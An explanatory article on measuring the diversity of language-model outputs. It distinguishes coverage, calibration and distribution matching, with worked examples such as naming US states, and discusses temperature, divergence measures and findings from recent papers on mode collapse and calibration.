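# Coverage, calibration and distribution matching: three different requirements on the diversity of a model's answers

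## What a diversity requirement asks of a model's answers

In research on language models, diversity means how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. It matters because many prompts have more than one acceptable answer. "Name a US state" has fifty correct answers, and "Write a short story about a lighthouse" has more acceptable answers than anyone could list. If a model always answers the first prompt with "California", each reply is correct, but the repetition is a problem when a thousand people ask. Repetition is also a problem when a researcher wants a thousand different practice questions from the model.

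Calls for more diversity in a model's answers often don't specify the requirement, which could be at least three different things. Coverage requires every acceptable answer to appear somewhere in a sample of the model's output. Calibration requires each answer to appear as often as it should. Distribution matching requires the output as a whole, including its wording, to follow a given set of probabilities. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so it helps to use the terms precisely.

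### Draws and temperature

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "New" has probability 0.2, "Mexico" has probability 0.3 after "New", and the output always ends after "Mexico", then the model outputs "New Mexico" 6% of the time.

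A prompt determines a probability distribution over the model's possible outputs, and each run is one draw from it. Draws are independent when each starts from a fresh context. If the model names twenty states in one reply, they are not twenty independent draws, because the model computes the twentieth from text that includes the first nineteen.

People mostly see one answer and judge the model from that. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, the vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile". Any one of those replies looks fine on its own. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and heard much the same complaint, that a single output misleads. Before programmatic access existed, one of them had recruited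 her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find the rare behaviours.

The usual control over the distribution is temperature, written T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2, and 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that as T falls towards zero, all the probability goes to the top token, and as T grows, the distribution approaches a uniform one. The ranking of the tokens stays the same throughout.

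Temperature is therefore an imprecise way to get more varied answers. Suppose that one acceptable token has probability 99.9% and that a thousand nonsensical ones have one in a million each. At T = 2, the weight of each nonsensical token rises to one in a thousand, so together they weigh about as much as the acceptable token, and half of all draws are nonsense. At T = 3, about nine in ten are. Banayeeanzade and colleagues find this pattern in real models: there are many unlikely bad continuations, and raising the temperature makes them more likely along with the rare good answers. In the experiments of *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), most models produced acceptable outputs at a steady rate up to T = 1.5, but the rate then dropped sharply, and at T = 3 it was no higher than 30% for any model. Raising the temperature also doesn't guarantee variety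 before quality drops. *SimpleStrat* (2024) reports that in a hundred draws at T = 1.5 for "Name one Great Lake in the United States", GPT-4o gave Lake Huron once and never gave Lake Ontario.

A higher temperature can even make whole outputs less spread out, because the software applies temperature token by token. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model of two binary tokens. The first token is nearly a coin flip, 51 to 49. If it takes the more likely value, the second token is another near coin flip; if it takes the less likely value, the second token is 99% certain. At a low temperature, the first token mostly takes the more likely value. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1/3 makes the less likely value more common, so the second token varies less often, and the entropy of the pair (the standard measure of spread) drops from about 1.55 bits to 1.53. The effect is tiny, and Mattei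 and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real models, but it shows that raising the temperature does not by definition increase diversity.

### From outputs to answers

The outputs "Texas", "I'd go with Texas" and "the Lone Star State" all give the same answer. Every requirement concerns answers to some degree, so somebody has to decide which outputs count as the same answer.

Deciding whether two answers are the same is easy enough for factual questions. Under the grouping instructions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), "Mount Everest" and "Everest" count as the same answer, as do "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter", but the Pacific and the Atlantic count as different answers. For open-ended prompts, the common approach is to judge by usefulness. Under the rule in *MemBubble* (2026), two outputs are different only if a user who has read one would probably benefit from reading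 the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

Whether that is the right call depends on what the stories are for. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed had the opposite case, in which the stories had many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The usefulness rule would probably count those as many answers, while someone who wants varied names would count them as one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) makes the general point that what counts as a meaningful difference varies with the task. In fiction, plot, genre and setting matter. On a maths problem, the solution strategies may differ, but the final answer should not.

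Even with the rule settled, applying it is error-prone. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, includes human judgements on whether pairs of outputs mean the same thing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a classifier on a thousand of these pairs and tested it on another hundred. The classifier agreed with the humans 78% of the time, compared with 79% for NoveltyBench's own classifier. A count of distinct answers to an open-ended prompt therefore depends on a sorting step that gets about one pair in five wrong.

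### The valid set, the target and the fifty states

The valid set contains every acceptable answer to a prompt. Validity is the probability that an answer drawn from the model is in this set, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues write as the sum of the model's probabilities over the set. If a model replies "Toronto" or "Puerto Rico" to the state question one time in twenty and names a state otherwise, its validity is 0.95. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the requirement that every valid answer appear.

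A valid set lists the acceptable answers but not how often each should come up. The target distribution gives the probability that each output should have. The same question can have different targets. SimpleStrat, whose question set CoverageQA includes "Name a US state", uses a target that is uniform over the valid answers and zero elsewhere. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) adapts the same question set but compares the model's answers with frequencies estimated from RedPajama, a large pretraining corpus in which some states presumably come up far more than others. Either target can be right, depending on the task.

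For the state question, suppose the valid set is the fifty states and we stipulate a target of 2% for each. Coverage requires every state to appear at least once in a sample of some stated size, say 500 draws. Calibration requires the model to name each state with probability 2%. Distribution matching requires the model to match everything the target specifies. If the target also fixes how many replies are bare names and how many are full sentences, and makes the draws independent of each other, the model has to reproduce that too.

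### Measuring the distance from a target

Researchers measure how far a model's answers are from the target in several ways, which a smaller question can illustrate. When asked to "Name one of the two Dakotas", a model says South Dakota 90% of the time and North Dakota 10%, while the target is 50% each.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make the distributions match. Some papers don't halve the sum. For example, the 1-norm in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) would be 0.8 for this model.

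Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions P and Q, with the weights taken from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Otherwise the order matters:

- KL(target‖model) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits
- KL(model‖target) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

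The two orders penalize different failures. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that, for human text, KL(human‖model) measures whether the model gives decent probability to everything that humans say, but does not guarantee that humans would say everything the model produces. If the model never says North Dakota, KL(target‖model) is infinite, while KL(model‖target) is only 1 bit. If the model splits its replies between the Dakotas but occasionally says "Winnipeg", KL(model‖target) is infinite, while KL(target‖model) stays small.

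An infinite distance makes sense when both distributions are known exactly, but usually we have only a sample of, say, a hundred draws. An answer with probability 1% fails to appear in a hundred independent draws about 37% of the time, and treating its absence as a probability of zero would make KL(target‖model) infinite just by chance. One remedy, which *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* discusses, is to compare each distribution with the average of the two. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence does this and takes the mean of the two results. For the Dakotas, the average is 70% and 30%. The target's KL divergence from this average is 0.126 bits and the model's is 0.168, so JS is about 0.15 bits. JS is the same in either order and never exceeds 1 bit. For the model that never says North Dakota, it is 0.31 bits.

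### Why one diversity score cannot tell the requirements apart

Many evaluations count distinct outputs or measure how far apart the outputs are, without using a target or a list of valid answers. NoveltyBench's main diversity score, as *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes it, is the number of groups of equivalent outputs among k draws. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) counts unique outputs in N draws and calls the count "Coverage-N". Verbalized Sampling uses the same name for the fraction of known correct answers that appear in the outputs. A plain count is reasonable for a task like writing synthetic data, because nobody can list the valid answers.

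The five imaginary models below compare the count of distinct outputs with TV on the state question, where the full list of answers is known. The counts are expected values, and TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of a single draw and the target of 2% per state.

| Model | Distinct outputs, 100 draws | Distinct outputs, 1,000 draws | Validity | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state 2%, independent draws | 43 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
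| States in alphabetical order, repeating, from a random start | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| California 51%, every other state 1% | 32 | 50 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Fifty European cities, 2% each | 43 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifty states and fifty European cities, 1% each | 63 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a thousand draws, four of the five models have the same score. One of them does everything right. The alphabetical model names each state equally often, but anyone who has seen one reply can predict the next. The California model covers all fifty states but names California about 25 times as often as it should. The European cities model never names a state. The fifth model has the highest score, although it is wrong half the time. A more sophisticated count would not help, because it would still depend only on which outputs are the same as each other, and not on a valid set or a target.

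Mean embedding distance has the same gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the score averages one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings over all pairs of outputs. For independent draws over equally likely answers, the expected score is the chance that two draws differ multiplied by the average distance between two different answers. That chance is 0.98 for fifty equally likely states and 0.5 for two equally likely answers. So a model that answers "Ohio" half the time and gives a soup recipe the other half scores higher than one that names all fifty states equally often if Ohio and the recipe are more than about twice as far apart as two states are on average, a condition that seems easy to meet.

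A higher diversity score is often an improvement, since models so commonly collapse onto a few answers. But a model can also be too spread out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted models to synthetic languages with known targets and found departures in both directions, mostly towards too much concentration. And if a prompt asks for heads 70% of the time, a model that moves from 70% to 50% becomes more diverse but less correct. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also concludes that when a prompt states a target, restoring diversity is no substitute for matching that target.

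The alternative is to report separate numbers. For forty questions like "Name a US state", Verbalized Sampling reports the KL divergence from the corpus frequencies, the share of correct answers that appeared, and the proportion of replies that were correct. These three measures would distinguish most of the models in the table, but not the alphabetical one, because its frequencies are perfect. The hundred replies per question were also not independent draws, because each call produced a batch of twenty.

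## Coverage: every acceptable answer appears

A sample of n outputs covers a valid set if every answer in the set appears at least once. Recall is the number of distinct valid answers in the sample divided by the number in the valid set, so a sample with 43 of the fifty states has a recall of 0.86. Coverage is a recall of 1. Repeated answers don't affect recall, so 500 replies that name California 451 times and every other state once still cover the fifty states.

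Whether a model meets this requirement depends on n, the number of draws. No model can name fifty states in forty draws. But a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every state will eventually appear unless the software discards unlikely tokens. A claim that a model "covers" the states must therefore include n and, because draws are random, a probability. For example, a testable requirement is that all fifty states appear in 500 draws at least 95% of the time.

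### How many draws coverage takes

An answer with probability p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected recall is the average, over all the valid answers, of the chance that each one appears:

expected recall = (1/|V|) Σ (1 − (1 − pₐ)ⁿ)

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, pₐ is the probability of answer a, and the sum runs over the valid set. If a model names each state with probability 2%, any given state has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of not appearing in a hundred draws. A uniform sampler therefore produces about 87% of the states, or about 43.

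*SimpleStrat* reports recall over a hundred draws per question. On a question with fifty answers, even a model that sampled them uniformly would score only about 0.87. On a question with five answers, such as naming the Great Lakes, a uniform sampler would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of missing any of them. GPT-4o failed to name Lake Ontario, so it was not sampling the lakes uniformly.

The number of draws needed to see every state is an old puzzle in probability, the coupon collector's problem, named for someone who keeps buying cereal until they have every coupon. When k states are still missing, the next draw is a new one with probability k/50, so the average wait is 50/k draws. Adding up the waits gives

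50 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 225 draws.

The last few states take most of the draws. On average, the first 25 states take about 34 draws in total, and the last state alone takes 50. The figure of 225 is also an average, and a sample of that size contains every state only about 58% of the time. The sampler needs 341 draws for a 95% chance of producing every state.

Those figures are the best case, because a uniform distribution has the highest expected recall for any n. Moving probability from one state to another costs the rarer state more than it gains the commoner one. Real models are far from uniform. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues computed the probabilities of the replies to "Randomly name a US state", a small number of states had much higher probabilities than the rest. The rarest answers then determine the size of the sample. An answer with probability 0.001 has only a 63%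 chance of appearing in a thousand draws, and it takes about 3,000 for a 95% chance. (The quick rule is 3 divided by the probability.)

Invalid answers increase the number of draws needed for full coverage. If half of a model's replies are not states and the other half are spread evenly over the fifty, each state has a probability of 1% and the average number of draws needed to see them all doubles to 450. This limits how much a higher temperature can help. On the state prompt, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability had moved to invalid outputs before the valid ones were close to uniform.

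### Separate draws and lists

This arithmetic assumes that each answer comes from a fresh context. When a model gives many answers in one reply, it can avoid repeating the earlier ones. A reply that lists fifty different states achieves coverage with fifty answers, while the uniform sampler needs 225 on average.

A model can do well on one kind of coverage and badly on the other. It might name all fifty states when asked for a list and still reply "California" to everybody who asks for one state. Recall over a list measures what the model can produce on request, while recall over independent draws measures what separate users would receive.

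Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected fifty answers per prompt in three ways, asking the model for one answer at a time, for two, or for all the answers it could think of. The prompts came from NB-WildChat, the part of NoveltyBench that uses real users' requests. With a randomly chosen model for each prompt, fifty answers included an average of 13.7 distinct ones when requested one at a time and 27.8 when taken from lists. However, the average quality score from a reward model (a model trained to rate replies) was lower for lists, at 3.7 rather than 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and later items in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. On another set of prompts, the listed answers were only about a third as long.

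For these lists, Liu and colleagues asked the models for everything they could think of, but most averaged between 4 and 14 answers per reply, so the researchers kept requesting new lists until they had fifty answers. The sample is therefore a mixture of the two kinds, with little repetition within a list but possibly a lot between lists.

That may be why recall levels off even on easy questions. On 23 questions with short, known sets of answers, such as the days of the week, GPT-4o's lists reached a recall of 90% after fifty answers, 93% after a hundred and only 94% after a thousand. Presumably each new list repeated the same familiar items and left out the same few. A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing both the total number of answers and how many came from each context.

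### Coverage weighted by quality

Recall treats every answer as either valid or not. That works for states, but jokes and book titles come in degrees. Liu and colleagues replace the count of valid answers with a sum of quality scores and call the result diversity coverage:

diversity coverage = (total quality of the distinct answers) / (highest total possible with B answers)

B is the number of answers collected. When the valid answers form a known list with no more than B entries, the formula reduces to recall. For an open-ended prompt with B = 50, the highest possible total is 500, from 50 distinct answers that score 10 each. A sample with 40 distinct answers that average 3 points scores 120/500, or 24%, the same as a sample with 24 distinct answers that average 5 points.

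Liu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. The best single model scored 23.8% on NB-WildChat. Picking the best model separately for each prompt raised the score to 33.0%. Choosing this way requires collecting and scoring answers from all 18 models, so they also trained a router, a small classifier that chooses a model before any answers are generated. The router scored 26.3%, a bit over a quarter of the possible gain.

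The 33.0% is probably somewhat too high, because the same fifty answers decide which model wins a prompt and what score it gets, so a lucky run of answers raises the score. The winners also don't carry over to other ways of asking. When Liu and colleagues kept each prompt's winning model but requested one answer at a time, the score was 14.7%, lower than the 18.5% of the best single model. Still, the router chose models without seeing their answers, and its gain over the best single model was statistically significant on these prompts, so at least some of the differences between models are real.

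A score of 23.8% means that the model got 23.8% of the points that fifty distinct, top-rated answers would have earned. Neither percentage is a share of all the acceptable answers. Nobody knows how many acceptable answers there are to "Tell me a funny joke", and the formula doesn't use that number.

Adding up quality also means that a model can raise its score by giving more distinct answers, even when the extra answers are poor. The highest-scoring single model was the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, one of the smallest in the pool. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of fifty, with an average quality of 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu and colleagues tested separately, gave 24.2 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.0 and scored lower, at 20.8%. Someone who needs a good joke would probably prefer Claude's answers. Because the lowest quality score is 1 rather than 0, fifty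 distinct answers of the worst possible quality would score 10%, slightly more than the 9.7% that Llama-3.2-1B achieved.

### Coverage when nobody can list the answers

Diversity coverage doesn't need a list of acceptable answers, but it can't show which ones a model missed. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) uses a large sample of human responses instead of a list and checks how many the model comes close to.

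They first turn every response into an embedding and compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions. For each human response, they measure the distance to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour, and they use the median of these distances as a radius. Each human response then has a neighbourhood of that radius around it. Two measures follow:

- LLM Coverage is the share of human responses with at least one model output in their neighbourhood.
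- The In-Boundary Rate is the share of model outputs that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one human response.

The paper's example comes from a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a rope. Four people answer "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model answers "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both lasso answers and its second matches the swing, but none of its answers is close to the belt, so LLM Coverage is 3/4. No human answer is close to the lash, so the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3.

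Yang and colleagues applied the measures to uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at two temperatures. For comparison, they split the human responses in half and measured how well one half covered the other. They used as many human responses as model outputs, 2,000 for rope uses and fan fiction and 500 for word lists. The model figures below are averages over the five models.

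| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Coverage at T = 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| LLM Coverage at T = 1 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Same measure, other people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-Boundary Rate at T = 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-Boundary Rate at T = 1 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Same measure, other people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

A second group of people gives answers close to only about 89% of the first group's responses, so this human baseline is a fairer target for a model than 100%. The models still fall well short of it. At the low temperature, they cover fewer than a quarter as many rope uses as people do, and at T = 1 a little over half as many.

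The In-Boundary Rate measures how often answers resemble what people commonly say, which is easy to mistake for validity. People score about 0.9, meaning roughly one human response in ten is far from all the others, and the models at low temperature score higher. An answer outside the boundary can still be valid, since a rope can serve as a lash.

These figures depend on sample size, as recall does. When the sample was cut from 2,000 rope uses to 200, the best model's coverage fell from 0.622 to 0.327 and the human baseline fell from 0.889 to 0.631. Even when Yang and colleagues pooled the outputs of all five models at both temperatures, which gave them ten times as many outputs as human responses, coverage stayed below the human baseline on all three tasks. The gap was tiny for word lists (0.887 against 0.894) but still large for fan fiction (0.785 against 0.885).

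The models mostly missed the unusual responses. Yang and colleagues ranked the human responses by how isolated they were. Of the most isolated 30% of uses for a rope, the best model covered 27%, while other people covered 67%.

### Is a neighbourhood an answer?

One objection to LLM Coverage is that it counts neighbourhoods in an embedding space, whereas coverage concerns answers. In the rope example, the four people gave three distinct answers (lasso, swing and belt) and the model gave two of them, so its recall is 2/3. LLM Coverage is 3/4 because two people said lasso, which therefore counts twice. The measure gives more weight to common answers, so it mixes coverage with popularity.

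The radius is also fairly large. It is the median distance to the fifteenth neighbour, so half of the human responses have at least fifteen others within that distance, and a single model output can cover many responses at once. For rope uses, those responses might well be phrasings of the same idea, but fifteen pieces of fan fiction are unlikely to tell the same story.

Yang and colleagues tested how often "close" responses are actually the same. Two human annotators and two language models judged 600 pairs of responses without knowing which responses came from a model or which pairs counted as covered. The measure did reasonably well for rope uses, where the judges on average found clearly the same use in 77% of covered pairs and 23% of uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they found a clearly similar theme in 52% of covered pairs and 32% of uncovered ones, but a clearly similar event in only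 32% of covered pairs and 11% of uncovered ones. The judgements are shaky, since the two human annotators agreed only 74% of the time.

So the objection is much stronger for stories than for short answers. For uses of a rope, LLM Coverage is a rough estimate of recall, with errors in both directions. For fan fiction, it mostly measures whether the model writes the same general kind of story as people, which is useful to know but isn't coverage of answers.

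The comparison with people is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the same radius and embeddings are used for both people and models. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and every model at every temperature still covered less than the human sample did on all three tasks. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on the radius. When the radius was set at the 25th percentile of the distances instead of the median, the models averaged 21% of the human coverage of rope uses. At the 90th percentile, they averaged 76%. The models did not match people at any radius Yang and colleagues tried.

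Yang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with fan fiction. The models wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts came from a fan-fiction website and were written for its readers. This mismatch may explain some of the distance between the two. The human baseline doesn't correct for it, because it compares website texts with other website texts.

### Other meanings of "coverage"

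Researchers also use "coverage" for several quantities that don't require every answer to appear. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), for example, uses the word for the probability that a model places on high-quality responses, much as *Spectrum Tuning* uses it for validity. The paper is about what makes later training work, and about methods such as best-of-N, which draws N replies and keeps the best. These methods need good replies to be likely enough to turn up, but they don't need every good reply to appear. A model that always answers "California" to the state question has perfect coverage in this sense, but a recall of 0.02.

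Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) calls this coverage in its mathematics tests. The always-California model would get a perfect score here too. Pass@k does respond to variety, though differently from recall. It can rise while the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and never solves another. Its average success rate is 15%, and its pass@10 is (0.97 + 0)/2, or about 49%. A second model that solves each problem in 15% of its attempts has the same average, but its pass@10 is 80%.

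Klypa and Cherednichenko found this pattern when they fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, once with the standard training objective and once with their own, which gives more weight to rare patterns in the training data. On the MinervaMath benchmark, the second version solved more problems at least once (pass@k rose from 30.9% to 38.6%) but was not right more often (the average success rate went from 15.1% to 14.7%). That is useful for finding solutions, but it doesn't show that the model finds every solution to a given problem.

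The last common meaning comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, and statisticians call this rate coverage. If a conformal method returns Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia, the set counts as a success because it includes Canberra. The guarantee usually covers one correct answer per question and holds on average over many questions. If a question has fifty correct answers, a set can therefore count as a success when it contains the one on the answer key but omits the other 49.

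## Calibration: each answer appears as often as it should

Unlike coverage, calibration depends on how often each answer appears. To define it, we sort the model's possible outputs into groups, with every output in exactly one group. The model is calibrated under that grouping if it produces outputs from each group with that group's target probability. The finest grouping that ignores wording has one group for each answer. A coarser grouping might combine the states into regions, and then only the regional totals have to match their targets.

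Invalid outputs need a group too, with a target probability of zero. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) handle them separately in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. One of their prompts describes somebody taking a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones and stops just before the colour. The next word should be "red" with probability 99/197, or about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Their definition of calibration only requires the probabilities of the two colours to be in the right proportion, so a model that continues with "red" 15% of the time, "blue" 15% and something else 70% would nearly satisfy it.

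For this reason, they also report the total probability of the listed options. In the marble prompts, this total was 54% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies) and nearly 100% afterwards. Tuning made valid answers more likely, but the tuned models generally remained poorly calibrated.

### Why the grouping matters

Suppose we want a random integer from 1 to 10, with a target of 10% for each, and a model answers 4 half the time and 7 the other half. It gives an odd number exactly half the time, so it is calibrated under the grouping into odd and even. It is also calibrated under the grouping into 1–5 and 6–10. But it never gives eight of the ten numbers, and over single numbers its TV from the target is

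½ (2 × |0.5 − 0.1| + 8 × |0 − 0.1|) = ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

This doesn't show up in the coarse groupings because errors within a group cancel out. The model gives 7 too often by 40 percentage points, and it gives 1, 3, 5 and 9 too rarely by 40 points in total.

TV over single answers doesn't allow such cancelling. One of the equivalent definitions of TV in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. In this example, the difference is largest for the set {4, 7}, which has probability 1 under the model and 0.2 under the target. A small TV over single answers therefore means that every coarser grouping is nearly right, while a perfect result on a coarse grouping guarantees much less about the single answers.

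GPT-4o fails this task under both kinds of grouping. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked it for a random integer from 1 to 10 in 200 separate calls, and 97% of the replies were 7. The TV over single numbers is therefore 0.87, and the share of odd numbers is at least 47 percentage points too high.

For richer outputs, the result can vary a lot depending on how they are grouped. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had six models write image-generator prompts, each describing a person in a coat. The instructions gave target percentages for gender, ethnicity and coat colour, and each model wrote 1,000 prompts in separate calls. The TV figures below are calculated from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B.

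| Grouping | Largest error | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity (five groups) | Hispanic 27.1% instead of 20% | 0.07 |
| Gender (two groups) | Male 29.3% instead of 49.5% | 0.20 |
| Coat colour (seven groups) | Red 39% instead of 14.3% | 0.44 |

All three rows describe the same 1,000 texts. Someone who checked only ethnicity would think that the model was close to calibrated.

A calibration failure can be hard to notice when the texts are varied. Zhao and colleagues also had each model write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions to spread the correct answer evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%. Even if no two questions were alike, a student who always guessed C would get more than half of the GPT-OSS-120B questions right.

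The grouping should therefore depend on what the output is for. An exam writer cares about answer positions, while someone building a balanced set of images cares about who is in them. It's best to choose the grouping before looking at the results, because if you try enough groupings, some will make almost any model look calibrated, including the one that only answers 4 and 7.

### Confidence calibration

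In statistics and machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to forecasts. Kalai and Vempala trace the idea to a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, whose example was a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, if a model is 80% confident in each of a thousand answers, about 800 should be correct. A model can have this confidence calibration and still produce some answers far too often and others far too rarely.

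In a survey of two equally large groups, 90% of one group and 10% of the other answer yes to a question. A forecaster who gives everybody a 50% chance of answering yes is perfectly confidence-calibrated, because half of all the people do answer yes. But the forecast is off by 40 percentage points in each group. Likewise, a model that simulated members of both groups by answering yes half the time would have a TV of 0.4 from each group's target. Kalai and Vempala point out that a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also trivially calibrated. These forecasts lack what statisticians call sharpness, because they don't separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

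The two requirements differ in who chooses the groups. Confidence calibration pools all cases with the same forecast, so the forecaster determines the groups. A forecaster who gives every case the same forecast therefore faces only one easy check. Calibration to a target uses groups fixed independently of the model and applies to each prompt separately.

They also differ on questions with a single correct answer. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 70% and "Sydney" with probability 30% when asked for the capital of Australia. This is consistent with perfect confidence calibration if the model is right in about 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident. The target for the prompt is still Canberra 100% of the time, so the model's TV from it is 0.3. The spread in the answers comes from the model's uncertainty, and more of it would be undesirable.

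A report that a model is "well calibrated" may therefore have nothing to do with the variety of its answers. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show clearly worse calibration after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They point out that these curves measure multiple-choice calibration, not the generative calibration they study.

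### Calibration by the model's own probabilities

Kalai and Vempala extend the forecasting idea to models that generate text. Let p(y) be the true probability of an answer y and g(y) the probability that the model gives it. Divide the answers into blocks in any way, and spread each block's total true probability evenly over the answers in it. The model is calibrated to p if its probabilities are the result of such a procedure for some division into blocks:

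g(y) = p(B) / |B| for every answer y in block B,

where p(B) is the block's total true probability and |B| is the number of answers in it. Equivalently, the answers to which the model gives probability z have an average true probability of z. This is the weather forecaster's condition, with answers in place of days.

Take four answers with true probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table applies the definition to five models.

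| Model | A | B | C | D | Calibrated under this definition | TV from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 |
| Averaged in pairs | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.1 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Slightly too concentrated | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | No | 0.05 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0.6 |

The uniform model qualifies because all four answers can form one block, with a total probability of 1 and an average of 0.25. It would qualify whatever the true probabilities were. The slightly concentrated model is much closer to the truth, but it fails because it gives each answer a different probability, so every block has only one answer and each probability has to be exactly right.

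The definition therefore allows a model to flatten the true distribution but not to sharpen it. That makes it a poor substitute for calibration to a target, since a model that drew all four answers equally often would pass while giving D two and a half times as often as it should. The definition does detect the more common problem, a model that has collapsed onto one answer. Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration as the TV between the model and p averaged over the model's blocks, which is 0.6 for the model that always answers A.

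A weak definition suits their purpose, because a theorem about calibrated models then covers more models. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as where a particular person had lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from general rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the facts that people will mention in future texts are not in the training data. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often this will happen, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate.
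2. A calibrated model has to give statements that it has never seen at least about that much probability in total.
3. The training data doesn't reveal which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to false statements.

The resulting bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

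The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. If half of the lunch facts appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches will be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result for perfectly calibrated models, whose hallucination rate is roughly the probability of the unseen facts, up to an error term.

A model that matched the true distribution exactly would be calibrated and never wrong. The theorem still holds with high probability because no training method can recover the unseen facts from the data. It gives only a minimum error rate. A model that gives every statement, true or false, the same probability is calibrated under the definition, but it would be wrong nearly all the time.

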